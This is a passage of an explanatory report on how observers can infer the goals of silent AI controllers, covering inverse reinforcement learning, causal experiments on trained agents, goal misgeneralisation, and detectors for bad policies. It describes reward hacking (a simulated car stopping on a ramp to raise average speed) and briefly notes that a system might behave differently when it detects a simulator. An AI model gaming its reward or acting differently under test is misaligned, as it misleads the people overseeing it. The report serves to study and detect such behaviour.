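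*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that actions leave many interpretations open when researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires behind them. *Math for AI safety* reports that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the world model from behaviour, even in principle. In transport research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the state description omits something relevant, the inferred reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. For example, someone who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed will seem to dislike bridges.

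Some researchers therefore estimate beliefs as well as rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) aims to infer the agent's reward, how the agent believes its actions affect the world, and how they really affect it. In experiments for *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard algorithm could not learn the rewards of users who misunderstood how their actions worked. It learned them accurately once the researchers gave it a separately estimated model of the users' beliefs.

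Richens and Everitt (whose work is explained in *Math for AI safety*) proved that an observer who knows a system's goal can recover an approximate causal model of the relevant part of its environment if the system responds well to a wide range of interventions. The observer finds the switching point, as before, but for many pairs of interventions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an observer can also recover the model a system acts on, with limited error, if its behaviour is highly consistent with that model across many goals. The junction controller takes no instructions, so nobody can give it other goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that for goals the agent doesn't pursue competently, a false model can fit its policy too.

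### Predicting a system in new conditions

Even if an observer knows what a system is trying to maximise, its behaviour in new conditions may be unpredictable. Bellot and colleagues prove this for a system that always picks the action it expects to be best, and whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the conditions observed so far.

In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and the AI has learned how often patients at each level recover.

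| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | half | all |
| Level 0 | 60% | one third | one third |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The record doesn't show whether treatment B would be the better choice for them. Everyone at level 1 has recovered with B, but those patients were at level 1 naturally, and the drug may not make the other 60% respond like them. If that 60% all did badly with B and well with A, 40% of all patients would recover with B and 80% with A. If they all did well with B and badly with A, everyone would recover with B and only 20% with A.

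The AI may believe anything between these extremes. The advantage it expects from B over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage it expects from A over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the record exactly. Among patients taking the drug, 80% recover with B and 20% with A in the first model, while 40% recover with B and 80% with A in the second.

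The general theorem compares one action's worst case with another's best case. Let z be the value that the change imposes, such as level 1, and let utility Y run from 0 to 1. For a system that observes nothing else before it acts, an observer can rule out action b after the change if, and only if, some other action a satisfies

P_a(z) E_a[Y | z] > P_b(z) E_b[Y | z] + 1 − P_b(z)

Here P_a(z) is how often z occurred in the record under action a, and E_a[Y | z] is the average utility on those occasions. The left side is a's average utility if a scores zero in every other case, and the right side is b's average utility if b scores one in every other case. With B as a and A as b, the left side is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8. A longer version of the formula covers systems that observe something about each case before acting.

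The inequality is hard to satisfy. If z occurs equally often under both actions, the inequality can hold only if z makes up more than half of the record. At 90%, an average advantage of a little over 0.11 in the cases where z occurs is enough to satisfy it. The shopkeeper's controller trained with no cars on the side street, so even if everyone knew its goal, this reasoning could not rule out any behavior once cars returned.

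Experience in several environments can narrow the range. If the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule anything out. Weaker assumptions also widen the range. Bellot and colleagues calculate that if the AI's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI has instead learned a proxy for recovery that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82.

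A similar result holds for fairness, if an AI counts as fair when it believes a person would have done equally well as a member of another group. If members of one group have an average outcome of 0.6, the AI may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed it by anything from −0.6 to +0.4. The range always includes zero, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI intends to be unfair in this sense.

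### Watching in more than one environment

Some of these ambiguities disappear when an observer can compare systems that share a goal but face different conditions. Suppose a controller can give a green light now, which is worth x, or wait one step for more cars to arrive, which is worth y, and both choices leave the junction in the same condition afterwards. With β = 1, the log odds of acting now are x − γy. If γ is 0.5 and the controller acts now 73% of the time, then x − 0.5y = 1. This fits a controller that cares only about the present (x = 1, y = 0) and also one with x = 3.5 and y = 5.

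Suppose a second controller has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9, and acts now only 27% of the time. Then x − 0.9y = −1. The two equations have one solution, x = 3.5 and y = 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general version of this. An observer who knows the policies of two agents with the same reward can infer that reward, up to an added constant, if the agents have different discount factors or their actions have different effects. The observer must also know both environments, both discount factors and the amount of noise, and each agent must choose well for its own environment. The environments must also differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if shaping a reward one way for the first environment and another way for the second gives the same result.

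Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that can be computed from the two sets of transition probabilities. Passing the test may not be enough in practice, because small errors in the data can produce large errors in the inferred reward. If the two discount factors had been 0.50 and 0.51, the log odds would have differed by only 0.05, and a measurement error of the same size could have made y look like 0 or 10.

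Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough to fully identify the reward if the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agents do, such as the weather. A junction controller might get a large reward whenever it rains, but its behaviour would never show this because its choice of lights doesn't affect the rain. This gap doesn't matter for predicting the lights. It could matter for the number of arriving cars, if the controller couldn't affect that number at first but the city later let it advise drivers on routes. The controller could then change the number of cars, and nobody would have been able to measure how much it valued that number.

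Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features also reduces the ambiguity. Using fewer features makes their weights easier to identify, but it also makes the list more likely to omit what the system is pursuing.

### A system that stays in one place

An operator usually has one controller at one junction, so can't count on having the comparison that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch require. The developer fixed the controller's discount factor during training, and changing it means training another controller. The environment does change, for instance when roadworks slow the traffic leaving the junction. But many deployed controllers no longer learn, so they respond to the same queues in the same way whatever their actions now lead to, whereas the theorem requires a policy chosen afresh for the new environment.

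Applying the theorem anyway gives a misleading answer. If the policy is identical in two sufficiently different environments, the only reward that fits both is the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, divided by β, plus a constant. The inferred goal is then just to do what the controller already does. A controller that keeps learning, or that plans with an updated model of the traffic, can provide real evidence of its goals once it has adapted.

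A regulator may be better placed than a single operator to infer a controller's goal. If a vendor trains a separate controller for each of fifty junctions using the same reward, the regulator can compare their policies to narrow down the possible goals, provided that all the controllers have learned the same one.

Knowing how a controller was trained is useful even at one junction. The shopkeeper would learn from the contractor's records that the simulated side street was empty, which explains her controller's behaviour better than years of logs could. The records would also contain the training reward, but *Math for AI safety* warns that a trained system often doesn't adopt its reward as its goal, especially when conditions differ from those in training. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts which goal it will adopt instead.

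Observers can also learn more about a frozen controller from its response to queues it has not handled before, because each new pair shows another part of its policy.

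## What do experiments reveal that watching does not?

In a log, some things may always occur together, so an observer can't tell which of them a system responds to. Suppose the junction controller also receives the time of day, and that it gives the main road long green lights every weekday at five o'clock, the only time that road is full. It may be responding to the queue or to the clock. Another year of weekdays would fit both explanations, but an experimenter could distinguish them by sending forty cars down the main road at three in the morning and checking whether the green light gets longer.

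This difference has a standard notation. P(long green | long queue) is how often the main road gets a long green when its queue happens to be long. P(long green | do(long queue)) is how often it gets one when somebody makes the queue long at a random time. If the controller follows the clock and rush hour lasts two hours a day, the first probability is 1 and the second is 2/24, or about 8%. If it follows the queue, both are 1.

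### Two agents in a maze

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind applied this idea to trained agents in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020). One experiment used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. The researchers trained agent A only in mazes where the pill was always in one arm when the floor was grass and in the other when it was sand, and trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In the mazes A had trained on, both agents nearly always went to the pill.

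To break the link, the researchers then picked one of A's two familiar mazes at random, decided at random whether to move the pill to the other arm, and let the agent finish. In a separate test, they changed the floor at random instead. They estimated each probability below from 1,000 runs, using a method that gives slightly less than 1 even for an agent that never fails.

| What the agent did | Agent A | Agent B |
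|---|---|---|
| Went left when the pill happened to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Went right when the pill happened to be on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Went left when the researchers put the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Went right when the researchers put the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Went to grass's usual arm when the researchers chose grass | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Went to sand's usual arm when the researchers chose sand | 0.987 | 0.497 |

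When the researchers put the pill on the left, the floor matched that arm only about half the time. Agent A went left when the floor matched and right when it didn't, so its probability of going left was roughly 0.5. Agent B showed the same pattern for the floor, which it ignored.

The experiment shows what each agent responds to, but that doesn't settle what it wants. A might want to reach the arm that goes with the floor, or it might want the pill and believe, as was true throughout its training, that the floor shows where the pill is. B's choices could still depend on some other feature that moves with the pill. Déletang and colleagues point out that it can be much harder to find what an agent relies on than to find that it isn't relying on the reward's location; in this experiment, somebody had to suspect the floor before it could be tested.

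### Pushing the agent off course

Another of the study's six cases concerns memory. A grass or sand tile at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end, and the agent can see only one tile around itself. One agent had an internal memory and the other had none, yet both turned the right way at least 97% of the time. When each agent was near the end of the corridor, the researchers pushed it over to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory still turned correctly with a probability of 0.996. For the agent without one, the probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position to choose which way to turn.

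A junction controller with no memory can similarly seem to take turns between the roads, because the road it has just served usually has the shorter queue. If a convoy arrived on that road just after its green light, a controller that only compares queues would serve the same road again.

In another case, two agents, blue and red, step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, chooses its direction at random, and the other usually copies it. However long researchers watch, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.5. If they force red to the left and blue steps right, the probability rises to 0.82. If blue steps left, it falls only to 0.36, because a leader would go left half the time. If they forced red's direction ten times and blue matched it every time, the probability would fall to about 0.003. If the lights at two neighbouring junctions always change together, an engineer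 could use the same method by holding one set on red.

Repetition helps only if the rival explanations predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a case in which psychologists went decades without an experiment that could separate two explanations. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. The other was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shocks, and animals that can end the shocks learn to suppress it. Both predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Researchers finally separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. According to the second explanation, this region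 produces the suppression. A day later, in a new task, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second explanation predicted.

### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists also use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether an animal is acting to get a particular outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and returns it to the lever. A rat that presses to get food should press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat cannot learn from new presses that the food is no longer worth getting. *Predictive representations* (2024) cites work by Adams and Dickinson from 1981 as an early example. It reports that behaviour tends to look goal-directed after moderate training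 and habitual after extensive training, so the same lever press can have a different explanation later in training.

A full animal might simply be less active, and *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a design that controls for this. Mice earned one flavour of a nutritional drink by pressing a lever. They had 45 minutes of free access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. They drank similar amounts both times, but mice with limited training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

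Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, argue that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. They describe a pigeon whose pecking failed the belief condition. The pigeon pecked at a light that had regularly signalled food. The experimenters then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. The pecking died out, which brought the food back, and the food's return started the pecking again. The pigeon went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials.

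They add that evolution makes automatic behaviour look rational in an animal's normal conditions, so observers can tell it apart from intentional behaviour only in abnormal conditions. Training has a similar effect on machines. A controller trained on ordinary traffic will look purposeful there, whatever produces its choices.

The test can also miss a real desire. Switching a rat from hungry to thirsty changes how hard it works for sugar water, but only if it has drunk sugar water while thirsty before. An experimenter who skipped that step could wrongly conclude that the rat wasn't pressing for the drink.

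Most silent controllers have nothing like an appetite to satisfy. An engineer could edit the reward function of the shopkeeper's controller so that releasing main-road cars earned nothing, and the lights would behave as before, because nothing computes the reward after training. By the psychologists' standard, the controller has only habits. This helps explain how it works but not whether it has the all-cars goal or the main-road goal, since a frozen network trained on either would give the same result. A controller that predicts the effects of each light and scores them before choosing would respond as soon as the engineer changed the scores.

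Researchers have tried something close to devaluation on systems that are still learning. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), an agent can reach two end points, worth 4 and 2, and learns to head for the first. The researchers then cut the first end point's value to 1 and train the agent only in the area around it, behind a one-way passage, so the agent sees the lower value but gets no practice elsewhere. If it can use what it knows about where its actions lead, it should now head for the other end point from anywhere on the map.

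*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) says that experiments on rodents and humans inspired this test. In the original version, the agent trained across the whole map again during the final phase. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) objects that most learning algorithms can adapt under those conditions, so the stronger test is whether the agent changes course while it still sees only the area around the first end point. Both versions test a method of learning, so an operator with a frozen controller would have to resume training a copy to use either one.

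Unlike rats, machines can be copied. Schulz and Scheuber point out that this lets an experimenter compare a treated machine with a copy that differs only in the treatment. They also propose a devaluation test for agents built on language models.

### Goals that training left open

Agent A in the T-maze is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known early example comes from the platform game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Only the coin had earned a reward, but during training,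 getting the coin and reaching the end had required the same moves.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. The researchers trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then trained some of them on a second object. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different history. Every agent was then placed in mazes containing two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. The pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. An agent trained on red crosses might, for example, have to choose between a red ring and a black cross, a choice it had never faced in training.

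Each agent's choices fit a single ranking surprisingly well. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object one score per agent. Excluding near ties, the scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Some features attracted the agents more than others. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. Overall, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. After the second stage, agents also still valued features of their first goal that had earned them nothing since. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned to value the new goal's other feature much less.

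Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, describes an agent's goals with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million. It simulates how training changes those numbers, using 57 fitted settings shared by all agents. In the simplest case, training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level, about 1.43, and divides this among the object's features according to how readily the network learns each one. In the simulation, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on red crosses ends up with a value of about 0.97 for crosses and 0.47 for red. Training on red diamonds gives 0.80 for red and 0.63 for diamonds. If such an agent then trains on a red plus sign, the object already has some value because it is red, so training adds less value to the new shape.

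The method picks the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near ties, but Brown and Young calculated this on the same agents they used to fit it. The average error in its predicted probabilities was 0.151 for those agents and 0.153 for agents held out from the fitting, so it did almost as well on histories it had not seen. Zero is perfect, and guessing scores 0.368. When they fitted the method only on agents with one training stage, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considers only the last stage. A version that ignores the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method.

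All of these agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, and Brown and Young ran each training history only once. The preference for shapes is a known tendency of such networks, so it may not apply to a controller that receives queue counts. More generally, an observer can find out what always went together in training, then separate those things in a test. In the shopkeeper's case, the contractor's records would point to a test with cars on the side street.

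### Questions in the form of goals

Changing the surroundings can also show whether a system has a model of what its actions do. *Math for AI safety* describes a hypothetical thermostat whose output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. A system that kept reaching its target temperature after such changes would have to keep track of what its outputs were connected to.

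An observer can learn much more about a system that accepts goals by setting it different ones. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that if such an agent is capable enough, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each result. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two ways to succeed.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a delivery robot's door opener works. The robot can succeed by first turning left and then opening the door at most k times in ten tries, or by first turning right and then opening it more than k times. If the robot is fully competent, its first turn shows which outcome is more likely. With an opener that works 70% of the time, the probability of at most six successes is 0.35 and the probability of at most seven is 0.62, so the robot turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. From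 that switch alone, the observer can work out that the opener works between about 65% and 74% of the time.

Longer sequences give more precise answers. If p is the true probability, n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and the agent always achieves at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

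For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. The researchers tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Random choices make the estimate less accurate but don't hide the model, as long as the agent always achieves more than half of the best possible success rate.

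The method needs a system that accepts goals, because each goal is a separate question. Nobody can ask the junction controller to bet on how many cars will leave. A car that accepts an address is more promising, but few commercial systems would accept a goal such as "open the door at most six times in ten". Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next step without its choices revealing anything about how likely each result is. Even where the method works, it shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

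### When the system is in use

Some experiments would be too harmful to run on live systems, such as blacking out a city to see which district a grid controller reconnects first, or holding up an ambulance to measure how a junction controller weighs the two roads. Experiments on live traffic are also hard to repeat, because drivers who meet a long red light may take another route the next day.

If the controller reacts only to its two counts, an engineer can test a copy of the software on a desk, and it will react as it would on the street. The engineer can feed it all 121 pairs of queues from 0 to 10, repeating each pair if the choice is partly random, to find its entire policy for those queues. This doesn't show what the policy does to traffic, because each choice of light affects the counts that come next.

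A simulator can supply those later counts. Déletang and colleagues describe one that can rewind a run, change one detail and continue with everything else the same. At the junction, an engineer could simulate one rush hour twice, with each car arriving at the same time in both runs, and make a detector fail only in the second. The engineer could also test collisions, floods and power cuts that no city would permit on a real road.

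The simulator shows only how the controller behaves in traffic that the simulator's designers thought to include. The contractor's simulator had an empty side street, so testing the shopkeeper's controller in it would not have revealed the problem. Real drivers may also react to the lights in ways that simulated ones don't. A more capable system might detect that it is in a simulator and behave differently there.

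Sometimes the observer has no simulator, either because no realistic one exists or because a company restricts access to it. Déletang and colleagues studied this situation with an agent they saw only once, picking up a red pill after the gate to one of two rooms had opened. They wanted to know what it would have done if the other gate had opened. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and used the two to calculate a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would still have picked up a red pill. The answer depends on the unknown agent being like one of the two they trained, and they say that no meaningful answer is possible without such a comparison group. An accident investigator with one crash to study and no access to the car's software is in a similar position.

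Small experiments may still be safe on a live system. Suppose that, whenever four cars are waiting on each road, an operator tosses a coin to decide whether to add one imaginary car to the side-street count. Under the all-cars goal with β = 1, the extra car raises the probability of a green light for the side street from 50% to 73%. Under the main-road goal, the probability stays at about 2%. A hundred decisions with the imaginary car and a hundred without it would be enough to show the difference, and no driver would wait much longer than usual. The same experiment would be dangerous at a junction where the system also uses the count to decide whether the crossing is clear.

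## What has been learned from AI that controls traffic?

In a traffic simulation, researchers know the reward they trained a network on and can measure everything that happens, so they can check whether an observer would infer the right goal. The best-studied case is a car that does not merge onto a highway.

### The car that stayed on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a neural network drove the rest. The network chose how hard each of its cars should accelerate or brake, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars just ahead and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but their proxy reward used average speed in place of commute time.

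Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Highway cars greatly outnumbered ramp cars, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars stayed on the ramp. At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward collapsed. Pan and colleagues tried nine proxy rewards in traffic and other settings. With five of them, results got worse by the true measure as networks grew, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

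Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 cars are about to drive two kilometres of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 80 km/h. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 90 km/h. Counting only these 21 cars, the averages an hour later are:

| | Car merges | Car stays on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 80 km/h | 86 km/h |
| Average travel time | 90 seconds | 248 seconds and rising |

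A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, but its travel time grows without limit.

Someone who saw only a car standing at the end of a ramp would probably think it had broken down or was waiting for a safer gap. An analyst with only the speed data would see faster traffic and conclude that the system was doing what its designers wanted. An analyst with only the commute data would see long delays and might decide that the system was incompetent or was trying to hold people up. All three would be wrong, because the network was good at raising the average speed and the delay was a side effect.

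Combining the three records helps, but they would also fit an overcautious driver, because a car too timid to merge speeds up the highway too. The network receives only the state of its own cars and their neighbours, not the average speed. If an experimenter kept those neighbours the same and removed every other car, the network would presumably still stop its car, even though one stopped car among three lowers the average a great deal. The average-speed goal explains why training produced this behaviour, but the network itself may have learned a narrower rule about when to stop.

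### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues also tried to flag bad policies without using the true reward. They trained networks of various sizes on four traffic tasks and one about Covid restrictions. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward. They dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. For each task, they chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy.

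In the traffic tasks, the researchers ran each unknown policy five times. Every ten steps, they compared the probabilities it gave to its possible actions with the trusted policy's probabilities in the same situation. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, mixes the two sets of probabilities half and half, then averages how far each set is from the mixture. It is zero when the two sets are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when the policies never choose the same action. Another, the Hellinger distance, compares the square roots of the probabilities. A policy's suspicion score was either the mean of these distances over a run or their range.

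The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, one aim underweighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging, one aim underweighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
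| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Covid, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which detector would suit which task. The best traffic score, 88.9% on the bottleneck task, is less impressive than it looks because the task had only three acceptable policies, which left 27 pairs to rank. The detector ranked 24 of them correctly. On the stopped-car task, the same detector got about 59 of 112 pairs right. One possible reason is that the trusted network for that task, which had a single layer of four units, may have had little exposure to cars standing still for minutes, so its actions in that situation would be a poor standard.

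A distance also doesn't show which way a policy differs. With queues of 3 and 4, a trusted junction controller with the all-cars goal and β = 1 gives the side street the green light 73% of the time. A perfect controller with that goal always does so, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the trusted one is 0.10. The controller with the faulty sensor does so 27% of the time, and its divergence is 0.11. The detector would rate the improvement and the fault about equally suspicious, though all three controllers have the same goal. But a controller with the main-road goal would have a divergence of almost zero as long as the main road's queue was much longer than the side street's.

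A large distance is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is only weak evidence about the goal. Andrews (2026), in *Washington DC deploys AI to monitor AVs*, reports that the city is planning this kind of comparison on real streets, where roadside AI will independently monitor autonomous vehicles and compare their behaviour with that of human drivers. A car that waited unusually long on ramps should stand out, whether the cause was caution, a fault or a badly chosen reward.

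### Later work on the same highway

Average speed was a sensible proxy as long as people drove normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated human-like driving on the same road and found that higher speeds went with shorter commutes. This correlation disappeared when they trained a network on speed alone, because the network reached situations that human drivers hardly ever create, such as stopping indefinitely on a ramp. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on this task, but they measured it on their networks' own driving. An observer can treat speed as evidence of good traffic only while the cars behave much as they did when the two were correlated.

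Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the ordinary policy earns. Human-like driving earned a true reward of −2.28 thousand, while the network trained on speed alone earned −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad. A network trained directly on the true reward earned −0.93 thousand.

Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised networks during training for departing from ordinary behaviour, measured either by the actions they chose or by the situations they reached. Small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the ordinary one, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. In that simulation, the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the ordinary policy (−74.8 against −72.6, in thousands), while the best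 penalty on situations gave −47.6. On the highway, the gap between the two penalties was small (−1.29 for actions against −1.15 for situations), so comparing actions is not always a mistake. They tested these distances for training policies, not for catching bad ones, but their results suggest that detection should also take into account the situations a policy leads to.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well under the worst true reward that is still correlated with the proxy during ordinary driving. In one version, each possible reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, so an engineer can see which features a policy is most likely to exploit. The weights describe the reward under which the policy would look worst, not the policy's goal. This version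 lost some of its advantage when tested on features missing from its training, so it depends on someone having listed the features that matter.

People can supply what a proxy reward leaves out by comparing outcomes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which a judge compares a run of the network trained on the proxy with a run of a reference policy and says which is better. The method then corrects the proxy, preferably by lowering the reward for whatever happened in the worse run. A judge who saw the whole run would mark it down if the car never left the ramp, without having to work out why the car stopped. In experiments with simulated judges, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

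Detectors have also been tried on other tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports on a set of detectors tested in 15 environments, mostly games and simulated robots. They caught 81.7% of reward hacking cases, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of false alarms would be higher where reward hacking is rarer than in the test.

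Researchers still use the highway task. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) reports that a driving policy produced by a language model substantially outperformed the best policy that reinforcement learning found with the same amount of simulated experience. If such a policy is ordinary code, an observer can read it even though the cars say nothing. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the task to study how to turn people's descriptions of what they want into a reward. It separates descriptions that someone could realistically give from more detailed ones that probably nobody would.

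### Inputs and consequences

Researchers studying traffic signals have mostly tried to explain single decisions. They often use SHAP, a form of feature attribution that divides a network's output among its inputs. SHAP starts from the output for typical inputs, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and averages the change each input makes over every possible order of switching. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists its use on traffic lights, cranes, and heating and ventilation.

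Suppose a typical queue is five cars on each road, and β = 1. Under the all-cars goal, the log odds that the junction controller gives the side street a green light equal the side-street queue minus the main-road queue, so they are typically 0. With 4 cars on the main road and 9 on the side street, they rise to 5. The side-street queue contributes 4 of that increase and the main-road queue contributes 1. Under the main-road goal, the log odds for the same queues rise from −5 to −4, and the whole change comes from the main-road queue. The shopkeeper could learn from the side-street queue's zero contribution that her controller ignores her street.

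She wouldn't learn why, because a controller rewarded only for main-road cars could have the same attributions. Attribution is also harder when inputs change together, as the queue and the clock do at rush hour. The survey describes a variant called Causal SHAP that accounts for such links. *ReShap* (2026) combines attributions with a simple imitation of the network, such as a decision tree, fitted to the situations the agent encounters. The imitation is easy to read, but it isn't guaranteed to match the network in other situations.

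Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, object that attribution explains a decision at a single moment but not its consequences. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) partly addresses this by calculating SHAP values at every step of a control sequence, but these values still don't show what a different action would have led to.

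Gozlan and Goldman's method, SPOT, needs the policy and a simulator. Starting from the current state, it draws 100 actions according to the policy's probabilities and counts how often each comes up. The simulator computes the state that follows each distinct action, and SPOT repeats the procedure from there, building a tree of possible futures three decisions deep. With four possible signal phases, the tree has at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 branches, and the counts show which futures are likely.

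SPOT then compares two paths through the tree. One takes the most frequent action at every step. The other starts with the second most frequent action and takes the most frequent one after that. For both paths, SPOT tracks queues, rewards, and the estimates of a "critic", a network that predicts future reward. Based on the comparison, it advises a human operator to TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

To test SPOT, Gozlan and Goldman simulated a four-way junction and left a stationary car in the northbound lane for ten minutes, too far back for the detectors to register it or the queue behind it. Two decisions after the car stopped, the controller strongly favoured its current phase, but SPOT advised the operator to switch to another phase that would reduce waiting. Fifty decisions later, SPOT advised trusting the controller. The SHAP values for the earlier decision showed only how much each detector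 reading influenced the controller, and those readings looked normal.

This example illustrates the idea more than it tests it. The warning came ten seconds after the car stopped, when few others can have queued behind it, so showing that the blockage caused the warning would require a matching run without the blockage. SPOT also doesn't detect the blocked lane. It can respond to the effects presumably because the simulator contained the stationary car, whereas a simulator in a real control room, fed by the same detectors, would not. Three decisions cover only 15 seconds. Gozlan and Goldman have yet to test whether the advice helps operators.

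SPOT predicts what a controller's rule is likely to bring about, but the network itself only turns 21 numbers into a choice of phase. A single tree is therefore no evidence that the controller chose an action for the sake of its results, though many trees could be. If a controller regularly passed over likely alternatives with shorter queues to keep the main road moving, that would be evidence against the all-cars goal.

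### A policy in one formula

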